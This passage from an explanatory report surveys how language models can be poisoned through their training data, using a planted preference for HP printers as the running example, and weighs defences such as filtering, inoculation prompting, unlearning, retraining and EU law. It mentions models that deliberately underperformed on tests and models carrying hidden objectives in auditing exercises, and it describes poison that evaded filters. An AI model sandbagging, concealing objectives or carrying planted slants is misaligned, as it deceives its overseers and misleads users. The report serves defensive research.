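Better auditors should also improve the results. The AuditBench investigator and Petri both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. If auditors had the original model, Kocher and colleagues' method could also give them a list of suspicious words to start from.

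Human auditors have a mixed record, and none of the published exercises concerned a brand. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found a hidden objective in a 2025 exercise. In another exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. According to Kocher and colleagues, the team classified only one model in five correctly. Some methods looked promising afterwards, but the researchers caution that success on models whose secret they already knew is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked without that knowledge.

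### Who caused the slant

Even if an investigator proves that a chatbot favours HP more than a clean baseline does, they still don't know who caused the bias or whether it was deliberate. Talaei and colleagues note that any supplier of data or training can introduce such a bias, and that ordinary training can do so by accident. The source might be HP, a reseller, a marketing firm acting without HP's knowledge, satisfied customers, or a judge model that favours the brand. A rival could also plant crude praise for HP in the hope that someone will find it and blame HP.

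Political slants are just as hard to attribute. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for Chinese Communist Party alignment in Qwen3 8B and in a DeepSeek model built on it, which may have inherited the feature. In Qwen, the feature could come from state media in the web text, from censorship of what other people post, or from the developer's own post-training. Waight and colleagues argue that a government can influence a model without intending to.

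Evidence of intent has to come from outside the model, such as payments, instructions to writers or records of who controlled the accounts that posted the text. The developer would then have to confirm that the text was in the training data and, ideally, train a model without it to see whether the preference disappears. Even if the preference disappeared, the seller could say it wrote the text for human readers and never considered that crawlers might collect it.

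## Keeping poison out and repairing a model

Defenders can act while the poison is still on the web, when a developer builds the corpus, during training, or after the model is finished. Acting early takes less work, because deleting a planted page from a corpus takes seconds, while a model that has learned from it may need retraining. Researchers have tested most defences on backdoors or false facts, so there is less evidence on how well they work against preferences planted without a trigger.

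### Comments on websites

Graf and colleagues suggest that site owners require an account to comment, limit how often people post, and use software that flags repetitive comments. They note that much of the benefit could come from a few large platforms. WordPress alone runs 85.2% of the pages they found with comments. A WordPress site they set up with default settings accepted automated comments without requiring an account.

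Nobody has measured how much planted text such rules would stop. An operator with many automated accounts could still post, only more slowly. The rules also discourage honest readers from commenting, which harms site owners, while AI developers get the benefit. Moderation doesn't stop paid articles, because the site owner has agreed to publish them.

### Comments in the corpus

Graf and colleagues propose that extraction software remove the comments below articles or filter them separately. This would fix a weakness of ordinary quality filters, which are applied to the whole page. But buyers also describe their own experience of products in comments, so removing comments might leave a model learning more from sellers.

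Graf and colleagues also propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare saved copies of a page from different crawls and treat it as riskier if new comments have appeared. This might expose a burst of comments on old articles, but it would also flag pages with honest new comments and miss any comment posted before the first crawl. Graf and colleagues tested none of these ideas.

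### Why single documents look innocent

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 honest comparisons of HP and Epson, evenly split, and someone adds 250 that favour HP. The corpus now has 750 pro-HP texts, of which 500 are honest. A filter that checks each text separately finds only opinions that real customers also hold.

Counting the comparisons that favour HP can detect a slant that no single document shows. If opinion were evenly split, about 625 of the 1,250 comparisons should favour HP, and the total of 750 is seven standard deviations above that. But counting can't identify the 250 planted texts, and a good new HP printer could produce the same pattern.

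Filters that judge single documents work well only when the poison looks odd. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a quality classifier rated all the artificially crafted poisoned texts as low quality. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on a harder case, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones. Most settings found no poison, and the best missed most of it. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), discarding the half of the training examples that the model predicted worst removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would.

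Unlike those experiments, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) planted a liking for something. The researchers told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that referred to the target, but other models trained on the rest still came to favour it. The 11 defences they tried on the data included a judge that knew the target and the method, and a rewrite of every answer by another model, but none reliably stopped the effect.

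This poison's effect depended on its share of the data, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Most of the training sets were entirely poisoned, so mixing data from several independent sources might weaken the effect considerably. Draganov and colleagues recommend checking where data comes from, examining whole datasets for patterns, and auditing the finished model.

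### Correcting the balance

A developer can sometimes reduce a slant without finding the poison. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) describes a model that favoured one retailer when judging the relevance of advertisements. Removing half of that retailer's training examples labelled "good" or "fair" reduced the preference, although some differences between advertisers remained. Removing a random half of all the retailer's examples did not reduce it.

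The counting model predicts this, because random removal leaves the balance of favourable and unfavourable examples unchanged. The retailer's advantage came from ordinary training data, but the same correction should work on planted examples of that kind. To make the correction, the developer has to know which company to correct for and what balance would be fair.

Searching a whole corpus for one subject can take little computation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for dangerous biological knowledge that starts with a simple list of terms. More than 90% of documents contained at most two of these terms and were not checked further. The rest went to a slower classifier. A developer could use the same approach to collect comparisons of printers and count how many favour each brand, but would need a separate list of terms for every market.

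### TildeOpen's propaganda filter

Tilde, a Latvian company, trained a model with 30 billion weights on 34 European languages and applied a political filter to the training data. In every language, it removed websites on lists of known disinformation sources, including the Pravda network and outlets under EU sanctions (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*).

The remaining Russian text contained strong anti-Western sentiment and anti-Ukrainian propaganda. The researchers therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

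Nobody knows whether the filter made the model less slanted. Bergmanis and colleagues did not train a version without the filter, because of the cost, and did not test the model for political bias. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda.

There is good reason to go beyond lists of websites when filtering out propaganda. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators judged whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported particular pro-Kremlin narratives. A list of propaganda sites caught only 35% of the pages that supported them, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative. Most of the pages it missed were from mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

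Having a language model read the pages worked better. GPT-5.4 found 69% of the pages that supported a propaganda narrative, and 73% of the pages it flagged did support one. But 18% of the pages in this collection supported a narrative, because the researchers had searched for such material. If only 1% of the pages in a corpus did, and the model's error rates stayed the same, about one in nine flagged pages would be propaganda.

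Tilde's topic filter avoids judging each page's viewpoint, but it treats a Russian dissident's essay on the war the same as a state newspaper's. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian text about the war mostly reflects the state's position, because Russian law punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison. They say EU law requires them to exclude the sanctioned outlets, but the topic filter was their own choice. They accept that it may remove social and cultural nuance.

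Building any filter of this kind means judging which views, subjects or languages to distrust. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can be used to suppress information. It cites a Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" material from their training data and compile keywords that violate "core socialist values". Filtering a public dataset also affects every developer who reuses it, and they may not know it was filtered.

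A topic filter might make later poisoning easier. If it removes most Russian text about the war, both honest and dishonest, it leaves a data void where a few newly planted documents would have little competition.

### Limiting what the model learns

The training method can also limit the effect of poison that gets past the filters. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a system prompt to the training examples that explicitly asked for the unwanted trait, then removed the prompt before using the model. They suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

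Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers generated by a model with a preference for owls. The rate at which GPT-4.1 named owls as its favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. Adding "You really love owls" to the training examples prevented this, and so did a prompt about hating owls, but one about loving birds did not. A developer using this defence must therefore know quite precisely which preference the data would instil. A method that recovers hidden preferences from a dataset, such as SALVE, could identify it. Tan and colleagues call the owl results preliminary.

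Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, report that penalising the model during fine-tuning for moving away from the original model's output probabilities also reduced the transfer of animal preferences. However, Feng and colleagues found that several other penalties and limits on change made such preferences transfer more strongly. A developer would have to test the particular penalty before relying on it.

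### More training after the fact

Further clean training is the simplest repair, and SFT removed most of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models. But clean training can also introduce preferences. Parikh found that DPO tended to favour brands that were less obvious to the base model, although the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.23). Extra preference training might therefore strengthen a planted bias towards an obscure brand.

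Training a model for a country doesn't guarantee that it will resist propaganda against that country. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared open models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users. When questioned in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly.

A developer who knows what the poisoning targets can train the model on counterexamples. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for models that judge answers and had learned to overvalue certain stylistic features, but average miscalibration fell by only 6.9%. Someone correcting a preference for HP would also have to decide when to stop, since too many pro-Epson examples would create a preference for Epson.

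### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular documents without retraining the whole model. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, tested whether they bring back what the model knew before. They trained Llama 3 8B on 3,000 passages containing false facts about 50 famous people, then gave three unlearning methods the same passages to remove:

| Model | Correct answers | Corrupted facts restored |
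|---|---|---|
| Before the false passages | 65.8% | |
| After the false passages | 45.7% | |
| After gradient ascent | 35.3% | 21% |
| After KL divergence | 42.0% | 39% |
| After negative preference optimisation | 63.4% | 73% |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by making every token in the bad passages less probable. The KL method pushes the model's predictions on those passages away from what they were. Both methods often replaced the planted answer with a different wrong one.

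Negative preference optimisation also lowers the probability of the bad tokens, but it stops by itself. If *r* is a token's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, the strength of the push is proportional to

2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β)

where β is a positive constant. This equals 1 at the start, when *r* = 1, as in gradient ascent, and falls towards zero as the token becomes less probable. The method therefore does less damage to everything else, which may be why the old answers could return. The model had evidently kept the correct facts, since the researchers never showed them to it again.

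The model recovered facts it had known well more often than those it had known poorly. In another test, the researchers corrupted the model more broadly by putting five famous names into unrelated Wikipedia passages. Accuracy on those people fell from 67% to 31%, and no method raised it above 33%. Pawelczyk et al. (2024) tested a wider range of attacks in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* and concluded that unlearning currently offers limited benefit over retraining.

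*LLM unbranding* (2026) comes closest to testing unlearning on a product preference. The researchers tried to remove 20 brands from models' answers, including descriptions that suggest a brand without naming it. Unlearning methods only partly succeeded, and some also suppressed mentions of brands in general. An optimised system prompt worked much better on all four models. The study aimed to erase brands, though, while a repaired chatbot should still recommend HP when HP is the best choice. A system prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model without the prompt is unprotected.

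### Retraining without the poison

Retraining on clean data is the most reliable repair if the developer can find all the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that retraining did not undo the harm from manipulating 1% of the data, even when the researchers knew 80% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf (2024) explains in *Potion* that the model relearns the trigger from the undiscovered examples.

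The counting model gives a more encouraging result for preferences. If 5,000 planted comparisons have raised HP's share of 25,000 from 50% to 60%, deleting 4,000 of them lowers it to 11,000 out of 21,000, or 52%. In Graf and colleagues' results, however, before fine-tuning, a tenth of the poison still gave their largest model more than half of the shift. A developer who removed most of the poison might therefore pay for a new pretraining run and still be left with much of the slant.

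### Checking answers against a trusted source

A developer can also check a model's answers without changing the model. Alber and colleagues compared their medical models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful, so these figures imply that about a fifth of the flagged answers were harmless.

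The check works whether an error came from poison or an honest mistake, and the developer doesn't need to find the bad documents. But somebody has to keep the graph accurate and up to date, and the check doesn't work for matters of opinion, such as whether HP is better than Epson. A chatbot could also pass every factual check and still mention only HP's strengths.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses data poisoning. It requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess credit, to have measures against it where appropriate. A chatbot that recommends printers would not normally count as high-risk. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already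 covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Since August 2025, Article 53 has separately required developers of general-purpose models, which include the models behind most chatbots, to respect copyright holders' refusals and publish a summary of their training content. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail, which Bergmanis and colleagues describe as saying that developers should use lawful sources, avoid known piracy sites, handle complaints and prevent their models from copying protected text.

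These rules protect authors more than users. A developer could follow all of them and still train on thousands of planted reviews. For the most powerful models, Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity. This requirement could plausibly cover an employee who tampers with the training data, but it is poorly suited to a stranger who posts a comment on a public website.

### Whether to disclose training sources

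If developers named the websites they train on, outsiders could search those sites for planted text and warn several developers at once. Much of the evidence about poisoning comes from the few projects that publish their data. Graf and colleagues needed Olmo 3's public tools to measure how comments survive filtering.

The same openness helps attackers. Graf and colleagues point out that someone targeting an open model can see which sources it uses and adjust planted text until it passes the published filters, though they don't know how much this would improve an attack. Commercial developers also have other reasons to keep their sources secret, because a list could help competitors and invite copyright claims.

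A list of the websites used for training probably helps defenders more than attackers, who can already guess that most developers use Common Crawl. Exact filter settings are more useful to an attacker, so developers could share them only with regulators and approved researchers. Publishing the list after training would keep it from helping anyone poison that model, but developers tend to reuse their sources, so it could still guide an attack on the next one.
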